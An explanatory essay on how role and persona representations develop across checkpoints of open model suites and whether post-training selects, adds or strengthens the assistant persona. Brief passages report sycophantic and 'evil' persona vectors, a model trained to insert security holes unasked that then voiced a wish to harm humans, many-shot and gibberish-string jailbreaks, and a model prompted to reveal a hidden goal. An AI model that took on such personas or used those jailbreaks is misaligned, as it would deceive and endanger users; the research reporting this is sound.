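# Tracking how role representations develop across training checkpoints and model sizes

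## Roles, checkpoints and model families

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Their training text includes court judgments, health leaflets, novels and forum arguments, so a single network can continue a text in the styles of very different speakers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how these networks work internally, have found that some of these styles correspond to measurable patterns in the network's internal activity. Most of them study finished models, but in a smaller and newer set of studies, researchers examine copies of a model saved during training to find out when a pattern appeared and what later changed it.

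When a user writes that a neighbour's dog has bitten her hand and asks what to do, a capable model instructed to answer as a judge will discuss who owned the dog, whether anyone saw the bite and the local law on an owner's liability. If instructed to answer as a nurse, the same model will tell her to wash and cover the wound, check the date of her last tetanus injection and see a doctor if the redness spreads. The request and the weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, are the same in both cases, and only one word of the instruction differs. That word changes the numbers the network computes to produce each new token, and some part of that change presumably carries the information that the speaker is now a judge. The questions are which part this is and when in training the network acquired it.

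### Roles, traits and personas

A role is a social or functional position that a speaker occupies, such as judge, nurse, teacher, user or assistant, together with the conduct people expect of it. A trait is a single behavioural disposition, such as rudeness or a habit of flattery. People in different roles can share a trait, since judges and nurses can both be rude. A persona is a whole character that a model can simulate, combining roles and traits, such as a judge near retirement who is patient with defendants and curt with lawyers. In a commercial chatbot, "assistant" is a role, but developers also train a set of traits into it, and the user meets a persona.

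Published papers often fail to distinguish the three. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) observe that nobody has precisely defined "persona" for language models, and that recent work uses the word interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". They don't try to settle the definition. They treat a persona as a behavioural disposition, which they specify with a verbal description and a scoring rubric. Their four personas (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) are all traits in the terms used above.

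Results about traits do not establish whether a network needs more or less training to represent roles. It might need much more, because rudeness can show in the wording of almost any sentence, while a nurse's role shows in what she knows, what she asks first and what she leaves to the doctor. It might also need less, because transcripts and plays label their speakers by role and hardly ever by trait.

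### The stages of training

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps. At each step, the network processes a batch of text, and the training program changes the weights so that the network would predict that text slightly better. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training.

Pretraining is the longest stage. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the release paper for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) devote 90 to 95% of their base models' training computation to pretraining, nearly all of it on web pages. The rest goes to midtraining on better-filtered text and synthetic mathematics. During midtraining, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, falls to zero. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) adds a further stage on long documents. These stages produce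 the base model, which continues text and has no fixed identity as an assistant.

Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, usually in three steps. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues training on example requests paired with good answers. Preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request, making the better answer more probable. Ai2's method for this step is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program can check the answers, as with a sum.

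Some base models have already been trained on instruction data, which blurs the line between them and post-trained models. The OLMo 2 midtraining pool contains 17 billion tokens of it. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues included both instruction data and thinking traces (written-out reasoning before an answer) in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. A researcher who finds something like an assistant role in the finished base model therefore cannot assume it came from ordinary web text. The last checkpoint before midtraining is a safer baseline for comparison with the post-trained model.

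### A role as a direction in activation space

All the models discussed here are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At every token, a transformer holds a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the list and adds it back, so the stream after layer 20 is the token's initial encoding plus the contributions of twenty layers. In Olmo 3 7B, which has 32 layers, the list is 4,096 numbers long. One can treat each list as a point in 4,096-dimensional space and ask whether the points for a judge's text lie to one side of the points for other text.

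The usual way to find out is to subtract averages. A role vector at layer *l* and checkpoint *t* is the mean activation when the model is in the role, minus the mean activation in a comparison condition:

**v**(*l*, *t*) = mean **h**(role) − mean **h**(comparison)

Here **h** is the residual stream at layer *l*. A trait vector has the same form. To build one, Moskvoretskii and colleagues write one prompt that elicits a trait and another that suppresses it, and let the model continue both. A second model scores each continuation from 0 to 100 on whether it shows the intended behaviour and, separately, on whether it is coherent. They discard continuations that fall short on either score, average the residual stream over the tokens of the rest, and take the difference between the two prompts' averages. Base models have not been trained to follow a system prompt, the standing instruction that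 opens a chat, so the prompts describe a character in the third person and then put him in a situation. The filter removes the most continuations at early checkpoints, where much of the output is hardly language.

A role vector depends on the comparison condition as much as on the role. Judge minus nurse, judge minus the default assistant, and judge minus the average of many other roles are different vectors, and a base model has no default assistant to subtract. Because subtraction produces a vector for any two sets of text, researchers need separate tests to show that the vector tracks the judge role rather than, say, legal vocabulary.

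A toy case with three numbers in place of 4,096 shows the arithmetic. Let the mean activation in the judge role be (2, 1, 0) and the mean in the default condition (1, 1, 1). The role vector is (2, 1, 0) − (1, 1, 1) = (1, 0, −1). Suppose the same measurement at a later checkpoint gives (1, 1, −1). Has the direction changed? Cosine similarity answers by dividing the dot product of the two vectors by the product of their lengths:

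cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The dot product is 1×1 + 0×1 + (−1)×(−1) = 2, and the lengths are √2 and √3, so the cosine is 2/√6, or about 0.82. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. In three dimensions, 0.82 is weak evidence of a relationship, because a random direction would have a cosine at least that high about one time in eleven. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.82 would be strong evidence that the two checkpoints' directions are related.

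Cosine similarity has two limits for tracking roles. It ignores vector length, so it stays the same even if a role vector doubles in length. It also requires both vectors to have the same number of dimensions. The residual stream has 512 dimensions in the smallest Pythia model and 5,120 in the largest, so cosine similarity can't compare their judge vectors. Comparisons between model sizes need another measure, such as how well each vector identifies judges in new text.

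Steering asks whether the direction has any effect on behaviour. One adds the vector to the residual stream while the model writes, and looks at what comes out. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use the rule

**h** ← **h** + *c* · *μ* · **v** / ‖**v**‖

in which *μ* is the average length of the residual stream at that layer in the model under steering, and *c* sets the strength. The scaling by *μ* is there because the residual stream changes a good deal in size over pretraining. Without it, one and the same push could overwhelm an early checkpoint and barely move a late one. In the toy case the default activation (1, 1, 1) has length √3. With *c* = 0.5 and the first role vector, steering moves it to about (1.61, 1, 0.39), somewhat more than half of the way to the judge's (2, 1, 0). If a real model then began to ask about witnesses with no judge in its prompt, that would be evidence that the direction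 contributes to the role and does not merely accompany it.

### The checkpoint suites

Few groups could produce the necessary checkpoints themselves. Ettinger and colleagues report that the base training of Olmo 3 32B took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 graphics processors. Everyone else depends on checkpoint suites, which are public releases of many saved copies of a model together with the data used to train them. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, a study of grammatical features, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) point out that when two checkpoints come from the same run, a difference between them cannot come from a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), data mixture or training objective.

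Besides the two Ai2 families, three suites matter here. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) introduced the first suite designed for this kind of study. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) repeated Pythia's smaller training runs with new random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the data. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes a multilingual family from Switzerland. The table gives figures from the release papers, with M, B and T for millions, billions and trillions.

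| Suite | Sizes (parameters) | Training tokens | Checkpoints | Data | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Eight, 70M to 12B | About 300B each | 154 per model: step 0, doublings from step 1 to 512, then every 1,000 steps (2.1B tokens) | The Pile, a curated English collection; a second set of models on a deduplicated copy | None |
| PolyPythias | Five, 14M to 410M, with ten seeds each | About 300B per run | The same 154 per run | The Pile, shuffled afresh for each seed | None |
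| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B, 32B | 4.05T, 5.6T, 6.6T | Thousands across the family | Over 95% web pages; instruction data and synthetic mathematics in midtraining | SFT, DPO and RLVR |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | 7B: 5.93T, then 100B midtraining and 50B long documents. 32B: 5.5T, then two midtraining runs of 100B and 100B long documents | All intermediate checkpoints, filed by stage and step | Web pages, academic PDFs, code; instruction data and thinking traces in midtraining | Think and Instruct lines, each with SFT, DPO and RLVR; RL-Zero (7B), by reinforcement learning directly from the base |
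| Apertus | 8B, 70B | 15T each | Intermediate checkpoints from every data phase | 1,811 languages, about 40% of the data not English | Instruct models, by SFT and then preference alignment |

Pythia's checkpoints have the most exact spacing, followed closely by those of the first OLMo. *OLMo* (2024) announces more than 500 checkpoints at intervals of 1,000 steps. Ai2's model page for Olmo 3, *Olmo 3 1025 7B*, lists checkpoints under separate labels for pretraining, midtraining and long-context training.

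Training steps are a poor unit for comparing model families because batch sizes differ. A thousand steps cover 2.1 billion tokens in Pythia, 4.2 billion in Olmo 3 7B and 8.4 billion in Olmo 3 32B. In Apertus, the batch size also doubles during training, after 8 trillion tokens in the 8B model and after 4.4 trillion in the 70B. If role vectors from several families were plotted against step number, differences in batch size would look like differences in timing, so tokens make the better axis.

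The suites also differ in how much of early training they preserve. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tracks how Pythia and Olmo 3 come to prefer correct word forms, such as the plural where grammar requires one. In Pythia the preference begins to grow before about 100 million tokens, which is fewer than 50 steps, and the suite has six checkpoints from that period besides the untrained model. Olmo 3 has no released checkpoints near that point. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* partly closes the gap for OLMo 2 with extra checkpoints for a 1B model. These come from a rerun that matches the original only approximately, and the two runs can be compared at 0, 21, 42 and 63 billion tokens. The missing checkpoints may matter little for studying roles, since a network that has not yet learned plurals probably has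 little representation of a role such as a judge, but this is a guess that only Pythia's checkpoints can test.

#### One data order across sizes

Biderman and colleagues trained every size of Pythia on the same text in the same order. Suppose a judge vector first passes some test at step 5,000 in the 12B model and at step 20,000 in the 410M model. Both models had processed identical batches up to step 5,000, so the gap can't be explained by the larger model seeing courtroom transcripts sooner. Researchers can use a tool supplied with Pythia to rebuild the batches between two checkpoints and count the transcripts in them.

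Pythia reports a study of factual questions in which model size affected the role of term frequency. After step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training, models with at least 2.8B parameters began to answer better on questions whose key terms were frequent in the training data. Smaller models largely showed no such link. All sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, so differences in shuffling can't explain the contrast.

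Models of different sizes still differ in several ways at once. The 12B model has six times as many layers as the 70M model and trains at roughly an eighth of its learning rate. Each size in the original suite is also a single run, so any difference between two sizes might be chance. Van der Wal and colleagues found that runs of one size with different seeds reach similar average accuracy, but their agreement on individual multiple-choice questions settles at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the ten 410M runs are outliers, with sudden jumps in their training loss. A difference in timing between a 160M and a 410M model ought to exceed the spread among seeds before anyone attributes it to size. Above 410M, the spread is unknown because the suite has no repeated seeds.

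Pythia's other weakness is its age. Its models processed about a twentieth as much text in training as Olmo 3 7B, and the release includes only base models, so it can't be used to study the effects of post-training.

#### Released stages of post-training

Olmo 3 is the natural complement because researchers can take the judge vector from its last pretraining checkpoint and look for it after midtraining, instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, all in a single lineage. Ai2's *Olmo 3 7B Think* also offers checkpoints from within post-training, so researchers can see when a change happens within a stage. The RL-Zero models may be the most useful for studying the assistant role because they go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. If an assistant direction sharpens in them too, the cause cannot be example answers written in an assistant's voice during post-training.

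However, according to *OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT Training Checkpoints*, a repository with four checkpoints from an SFT run, instruction tuning of the Instruct model starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the Instruct chain as going directly from base to SFT. This is a natural way to label the released files, but the difference between those two files also includes the effects of the Think stage. The Instruct run is short, at 3,252 steps and about 3.4 billion tokens, well under a thousandth of pretraining.

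OLMo 2 offers more for studying post-training at several sizes. The same inventory in *Answering in the User's Variety* lists base, SFT, DPO and final models at 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B. However, Walsh and colleagues ran midtraining three times for the 7B model and four times each for the 13B and 32B, with a different data order each time, and averaged the weights. The finished base models at these three sizes are therefore not checkpoints from any single run. Olmo 3 32B is also an average, of two runs.

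Apertus is most useful for checking results from the other model families, because it differs from them in tokenizer, languages and training recipe. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used the 8B model this way, to test whether their findings on traits in Olmo 3 held in another model. At 13.5 trillion tokens, Apertus's data mixture changes just as the learning rate starts its final descent, so a role vector that changed direction there would have two possible causes.

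### Three questions

These suites and measurements can be used to study when roles appear, what changes with model size, and what post-training creates. A role's onset is the earliest checkpoint at which a given test detects its representation, so it depends on the test as well as the model. For example, a method that needs fluent text from the model cannot detect a role before the model is fluent. Larger models might form the same roles sooner, or they might represent them more abstractly, so that a judge vector found in courtroom dialogue also works in a letter or a fable. Their representations might also be more robust to changes in prompt and seed. Post-training might build the assistant that users talk to as a new structure, or it might make one of the base model's many existing characters the default.

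## Three accounts of where a model's roles come from

Researchers disagree about whether post-training creates the assistant or finds it already present in the base model, though they seldom respond to one another directly. In the selection account, a network learns many characters during pretraining, and post-training selects one of them. In the addition account, post-training creates something that had no counterpart in the pretrained model. In the late-expression account, the base model already represents the role, and post-training gives that representation control over what the network writes.

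There is little dispute about where roles such as judge and nurse come from. Pretraining text includes court judgments and health leaflets, so a model is unlikely to learn about judges first from example chats. The accounts differ on the origin of the assistant role, an AI speaker that writes only its own turns in a conversation with a user.

### Selection

The selection account starts from what a network must learn to predict text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) first point out that a network that can continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 must have some grasp of long multiplication. They apply the same reasoning to text about people, using a short story partly written by the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself,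 and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story sensibly, a network must keep track of what each of them wants and knows. A network that predicts text well has therefore learned to model characters, which they call personas.

This argument leaves open whether the network stores a character in a form anyone could find. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) looked for such a representation in a small recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) trained on 10,000 articles from an invented encyclopedia. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and a third believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. The training data didn't label the authors, but a linear classifier could tell which kind of author had written an article 98% of the time from the network's activations at the fifth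 token. Andreas then set the network's starting state to the average activation from the first group's articles, and 89% of the time it wrote what that group believed. This is close to steering with a role vector, although the average carried a set of beliefs rather than a role or trait. Training on prediction alone had produced a representation of the author that affected the output. Andreas makes a weaker claim about real language models, that they sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of this kind.

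The essay *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, separates the network (the simulator) from the characters it produces (the simulacra). Janus compares the network to a law of physics, which applies equally to rocks and to agents with opposite aims. Such a network can simulate characters with any goal and any level of skill up to the limit of its own capability. That limit is one reason to expect larger models to play more demanding roles.

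Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as maintaining many possible characters at once and narrowing them down as the conversation goes on. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object but has not settled on one. If the user regenerates its final answer, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. They take no position on whether the network explicitly represents any of these characters, so their description could be right even if nobody ever found a role vector.

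Marks and colleagues claim no originality for these ideas. They explain how post-training relates to them, and state the persona selection model as two claims. The first is that during pretraining, a network learns to simulate many personas based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its data. The second is that post-training then refines the network's model of one persona, the Assistant, which is the character users mainly deal with.

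The forum copy of the post, *the persona selection model*, gives a more formal version. Pretraining leaves the network with a distribution over hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example pairs an input *x* with an output *y*. It raises the weight of the hypotheses on which the Assistant would answer *x* with *y*, and lowers the weight of the others. As Bayes' rule, this is

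P(persona | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(persona) · P(*y* | *x*, persona)

Suppose a base model gives a weight of 0.2 to a patient Assistant, 0.5 to a curt one and 0.3 to a sarcastic one, and that these three would write a certain patient answer with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. After one training example with that answer, the weights are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12. After a second, they are about 0.76, 0.21 and 0.03. After many more, nearly all the weight would be on the patient Assistant. The curt one's weight never reaches zero, though, and a suitable prompt can bring it back. *The persona selection model* explains many-shot jailbreaks in the same way, since a prompt full of examples in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests is overwhelming evidence that it complies with all of them.

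Marks and colleagues expect post-training to reuse an existing character, much as evolution adapted one ancestral forelimb for many purposes, because this is simpler than making a new one. A network that can already simulate people with all sorts of goals can fit the post-training examples by adjusting one of those people, since nearly all the examples are conversations that a helpful, knowledgeable person might have had. This is a plausible guess about how networks learn, and there is some evidence for it in their internal representations. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into separate features, mostly carry over from base to post-trained models, and the Assistant Axis, the direction separating the default assistant from a model's other roles, is present in base models too.

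The selection account also makes sense of some strange results about traits. When researchers trained a language model to insert security holes into code without being asked, it also expressed a wish to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the user's prompt in each training example asked for insecure code. On this account, sabotaging a user's program unasked is evidence of malice, while supplying insecure code on request is evidence only of obedience. These results came before the persona selection model, so they don't test it as a new prediction would.

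*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to a test. It fine-tunes a model only on third-person stories about human characters, and the Assistant takes on traits from the characters it resembles. The simple updating rule doesn't obviously predict this transfer, because nothing in the stories describes the Assistant. The transfer would follow if the network used some of the same internal mechanisms for the Assistant and for people in fiction, which selection also requires.

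#### What selection leaves open

*The persona selection model* does not claim that the Assistant explains everything a chatbot does, or that the Assistant is a single character who stays the same in every context. It accepts that a chatbot can fall out of character. For example, Claude Opus 4.5, given only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, continued as though it were in the middle of a Python program. The paper also accepts that the network may simulate the Assistant imperfectly and that post-training can teach new abilities. No character in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so on this view the network learns in post-training that the Assistant knows it.

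Allowing for new abilities makes the account much harder to refute. In the arithmetic above, a hypothesis with a starting weight of zero stays at zero however many examples favour it, so strict selection can't produce anything new. But if each new ability counts as a fact learned about an old character, the account can fit almost any change from post-training.

Marks and colleagues treat what they call complicating evidence in a similar way. Chatbots state that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscount the letters in "strawberry". Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its preliminary reasoning, said in its answer that this was incorrect, and then apologised and reversed itself. Attackers can also use optimisation to find near-gibberish strings that make a chatbot comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. It is hard to imagine a character whom such a string would persuade.

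They reply that the network is still simulating the Assistant, but badly. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may have intended the mistake or not known better, but either way he was writing a character. That explanation would fail only if the line had some other purpose, such as carrying a coded message. The reply works well for miscounted letters but is weaker for the gibberish strings, because a badly simulated Assistant and no Assistant at all could produce the same text, and only a measurement inside the network could distinguish them.

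Papers also disagree somewhat about what post-training selects. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes the assistant as a "privileged persona" that post-training makes the network favor over the other characters it can play. It adds that many of those characters may lack a profile stable enough to identify again, and so may not be personas by the paper's definition. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) treats the idea that models simulate personas as a hypothesis, and describes an assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers rather than based on a single one. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) predicts that base models should already contain all the "ingredients" of the post-trained persona.

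A ready-made assistant character in a base model should have a direction of its own, whereas the ingredients for one might be scattered over the directions for teacher, clerk, politeness and a dozen others. With enough such directions, one could reconstruct nearly any vector, so a fair test of the ingredients account has to fix the list of ingredients in advance.

### Addition

No single paper is the main source for the addition account, so it has to be pieced together from concessions and side remarks. Perhaps its clearest statement comes from Marks and colleagues, who raise and reject the possibility that the network learned the Assistant from scratch, with behaviour and internal representations unrelated to those of any character in the pretraining text.

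One argument for this account is that the assistant's situation is unusual. People in a forum thread both ask and answer, and a base model continuing a chat transcript will write the next question as readily as the next reply. Post-training consists almost entirely of dialogues between a user and an assistant, and it trains the model only on the assistant's side. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes a pretrained model as a mixture of speakers whose moods, beliefs and goals are never labeled in the training text. Instruction tuning then aims for predictable answers in one consistent voice, and according to the paper this removes the model's flexibility to take on whatever personality suits the context. Losing that flexibility does not require new structure, since a model that had only selected an existing character would also have one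 voice. But few novels or forum threads could teach a model a fixed boundary between its own turns and the user's.

Models can learn about AI speakers from pretraining text, since fiction had HAL 9000 and the Terminator long before there were chatbots built on large language models. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model named making paperclips as the goal, which is the stock ambition in stories about rogue AI. They find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training would have encouraged that goal. Web text also now contains much about earlier chatbots, so later models can learn the chatbot role in pretraining. Pythia's training text, the Pile, dates from 2020, before ChatGPT. A search for an AI-speaker direction might therefore succeed in Olmo 3's pretraining checkpoints and fail in Pythia's only because their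 training texts differ.

A second argument is that training can, in principle, work without existing characters to select from. Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman players of chess and Go from random starting weights, with no human games to learn from. The evidence for language models is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, and another in which small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Both studies concern abilities, and a network might need to learn chess tactics in post-training without needing a new character.

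Their most suggestive experiment for the addition account uses a coin flip. A user tells the chatbot that it will calculate a dice probability if the coin lands heads and plan the poisoning of a city's water supply if it lands tails, and the text breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it prefers, while its base model gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The unfinished sentence is in the user's turn, so the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant was not writing. The experiment measures a preference rather than a role, but it shows that post-training did more than change which character speaks in the assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the network writes. If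 so, the user and the Assistant are less separate than an addition account might imply.

Post-training could also make a smaller addition, keeping the old characters but giving the network a new way to choose among them. Marks and colleagues call this mechanism a router. Suppose a base model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, post-training has added only the switch, since both characters are honest and were already in the base model. A researcher who looked only for Alice and Bob would find both in the base model and wrongly conclude that post-training had added nothing.

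Proponents of the selection account expect such additions to grow. In *The persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the same theory, Anthropic worries that longer and more intensive post-training will make AI systems "less persona-like", since pretraining is what teaches them to simulate personas. Marks and colleagues, who work with the models daily, add that the theory did not intuitively seem to them a weaker guide during 2025, although post-training scaled up substantially that year. They present this only as an impression.

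They also admit that the evidence may be biased. Representations that a network reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones it learns from scratch afterwards. If so, researchers using present methods would find mostly reused structure even if there were also a lot of new structure. Features specific to chat models do exist, but it is unclear how much they matter.

### Late expression

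According to the late-expression account, a base model already contains a readable representation of an assistant, but this representation has little effect on the model's output because topic, format and other features that help predict the next token have more influence. In this account, post-training strengthens the assistant representation's effect until it outweighs those other features.

The nearest evidence is about emotions and traits. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes, simple classifiers that read activations, detected emotional content as well in base models as in instruction-tuned ones. Alignment training rearranged the geometry of the emotion representations but did not create them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues similarly conclude that post-training changes how strongly a model expresses a trait without erasing the direction formed in pretraining. In their results,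 most of the suppression of trait expression happens at the DPO stage.

*Whether, Not Which* reports a result that fits persona selection and late expression equally well, although it presents the result as exactly what the persona selection model predicts. On both accounts the base model already has the representation, but they differ over whether it affects the model's output before post-training. On the selection account, a base model can already play the assistant if the prompt calls for it, and post-training makes this character the default. Pushing the base model along its assistant direction should therefore produce assistant-like text. If late expression is right, the same push should do little before post-training and much more afterwards, even though a probe reads the role equally well both times. The network in Andreas's encyclopedia example favours selection, since it learned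 to represent its authors and to write as them without any post-training. But it was tiny, and its texts differed in almost nothing except who wrote them, so little besides the author's beliefs could affect what it wrote.

The simplest form of late expression, in which post-training strengthens all roles by the same factor, looks wrong. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compares models before and after stages of training and measures how persona attributes affect their answers, though not their internal representations. Most effects kept their direction, but training strengthened some more than others, and a model could become more responsive to personas overall while becoming less responsive to a particular attribute. The researchers fitted separate multipliers for attributes and tasks on 181 questions. On 45 new questions, these predicted the effects better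 than a single shared multiplier in six of seven model pairs, going by point estimates. A defensible late-expression account must therefore allow post-training to strengthen some links between role and behaviour and weaken others. It also needs a reason, stated in advance, why the assistant's link should be among those that grow stronger.

### What each account predicts

None of these accounts included predictions about checkpoints, so the entries below are inferences from each account's claims. "Base model" means the last checkpoint before midtraining. Where all three predictions are the same, confirming them gives no reason to prefer any account. Where only the predictions from selection and late expression match, the result can be evidence for or against addition but can't distinguish between the other two.

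| Measurement | Selection | Addition | Late expression | Which accounts agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset of everyday roles, such as judge | Pretraining | Pretraining | Pretraining | All three |
| Onset of the assistant role | Pretraining, as a character or as ingredients | Post-training | Pretraining | Selection and late expression |
| Growth in size: detecting everyday roles in new kinds of text | Improves | Improves | Improves | All three |
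| Growth in size: the assistant role in base models | Detection and steering improve together | No reliable assistant direction at any size | Detection improves, steering stays weak | None |
| Base and post-trained models: the assistant direction | Largely the same | Largely new | Largely the same | Selection and late expression |
| Base and post-trained models: steering towards the assistant | Works in both | Works only after post-training, with a new direction | Weak in the base model and strong after post-training, with the same direction | None |
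| Base and post-trained models: effect of longer post-training | The assistant becomes a firmer default, near its old direction | The assistant moves further from anything in the base model | The old direction gains more control over behaviour | None |

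## Whether a role vector measures a role

Selection, addition and late expression all make predictions about detecting a role in a network's activations and steering with it. Detection and steering both depend on the role vector, but a vector labelled "judge" might represent only legal subject matter or a habit of long answers. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, checked this for six occupations. They point out that earlier work counted a direction as valid if it predicted or steered the behaviour it was named after. They first ask whether the direction consistently represents the role, and only then whether it controls what the model writes.

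### Six occupations and ninety questions

The roles are a mergers-and-acquisitions lawyer, a professor of corporations law, a general professor, an administrative assistant, an athlete and a cashier. The models are Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both are post-trained, so the results apply to finished assistants and only indirectly to base models.

The model answers the same 90 questions in every role, 15 from each role's own field, so it also answers the lawyer's questions as the cashier. For each question, the researchers subtract the activation from the model's default answer from the activation from its answer in the role. Both answers share the question's topic, so much of the topic cancels out. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, grades each answer from 0 to 3 on how well it expresses the role, and separately on coherence. Only coherent answers that score at least 2 for the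 role count toward the average difference. The 15 questions from the role's own field get the same total weight as the other 75. The researchers repeated all this 30 times per role at several sampling temperatures, which control how random the choice of each token is.

The 30 vectors for each role agree closely. At temperatures above zero, their average pairwise cosine is between 0.90 and 0.98 in Qwen and between 0.91 and 0.97 in Llama, depending on the role. Every vector is closer to its own role's average than to any other role's. However, all 30 runs used the same role prompt and the same questions, so their agreement shows that sampling noise is small, but not how much rewording the prompt would change the vector's direction.

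The lawyer and the law professor are the hardest pair to tell apart, since they know the same law and differ mainly in what they do with it. At temperature 1, their vectors are 49 to 53° apart in Qwen, depending on the layer, and 37° apart in Llama. The cosines are about 0.6 and 0.8, so the vectors are distinct but overlap a good deal. The two professors are slightly further apart, at 54 to 58° in Qwen and 42° in Llama.

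Much of the overlap comes from a direction common to all six roles, which accounts for 36 to 76% of each vector's squared length in Qwen and 65 to 84% in Llama. It may be a general shift that comes with taking on any role. The researchers ruled out answer length and formatting as explanations, and suggest comparing the shared direction with the Assistant Axis. Without it, the lawyer and law professor vectors are 78 to 80° apart in Qwen and about 76° in Llama. Subtracting a group's average pushes its members apart, and six vectors of equal length that sum to zero have an average cosine of −1/5, or about 102°. By that standard, the two roles still resemble each other, even though the angles between them are close to 90°.

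The third check compares a vector built only from the role's own field with one built only from the other fields. At temperature 1, the two have a mean cosine of 0.79 in Qwen, compared with 0.37 when they come from different roles. In Llama the gap is narrower, 0.77 compared with 0.55. The check failed only for Llama's cashier at temperature 0.5, where just 10% of the vectors from other fields were closest to the cashier's own-field average. All of them matched after the shared direction was removed, so that direction had been masking the cashier's signal.

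### What the vectors do to behaviour

The researchers then added each vector to the model's activations while it answered without a role prompt. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent and scored the full 3 points for the role. In Qwen at temperature 1, steering raised the success rate from 9.3% to 32.0%. Success is rare because five sixths of the questions come from outside the role's field, and few answers to those questions give a cashier, for example, much chance to sound like one. The table compares this result with the other conditions. For the identification columns, the judge saw all six roles and guessed which one the answer came from. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

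| Condition | Qwen: gain in success over unsteered (points) | Qwen: role identified | Llama: gain in success over unsteered (points) | Llama: role identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | 17.0% | – | 17.2% |
| Random vector of the same size | 2 | 16.1% | −1 | 17.0% |
| Role vector alone | 23 | 36.9% | 7 | 26.5% |
| Role prompt alone | 25 | 37.8% | 27 | 55.9% |
| Role prompt and vector | 33 | 49.8% | 35 | 58.7% |

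The effect in Qwen is specific to the role. Steering towards the lawyer raises scores on the lawyer's rubric but hardly raises them on the other five, and a random vector does almost nothing. But steering doesn't beat telling the model which role to play. On questions from the role's own field, the prompt succeeds 80.0% of the time and the vector 55.6%. Llama's gain of 7.0 points appears only at temperature 0, and at higher temperatures Sampedro Mazon and colleagues could not distinguish steered answers from unsteered ones. Adding the vector at low strength to the prompt helped in both models but made the answers somewhat less coherent.

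The researchers tested whether a vector, which is applied at every token, holds a role longer than an instruction that gets further away as the conversation continues. They ran 18 conversations of 30 turns per condition. In Qwen, the prompted model's average role score fell from 2.37 in the first five turns to 2.19 in the last five, and the steered model's fell from 2.42 to 2.32, but the rates of decline were not reliably different (*p* = 0.071). The prompt and vector together started highest, at 2.62, but ended at 2.21, about the same as the prompt alone. Over the last five turns, steering scored 13.3 points higher than prompting on success, but the researchers chose that window after seeing their first results and treat the difference as suggestive. In Llama, the steered model scored lower than the prompted one throughout.

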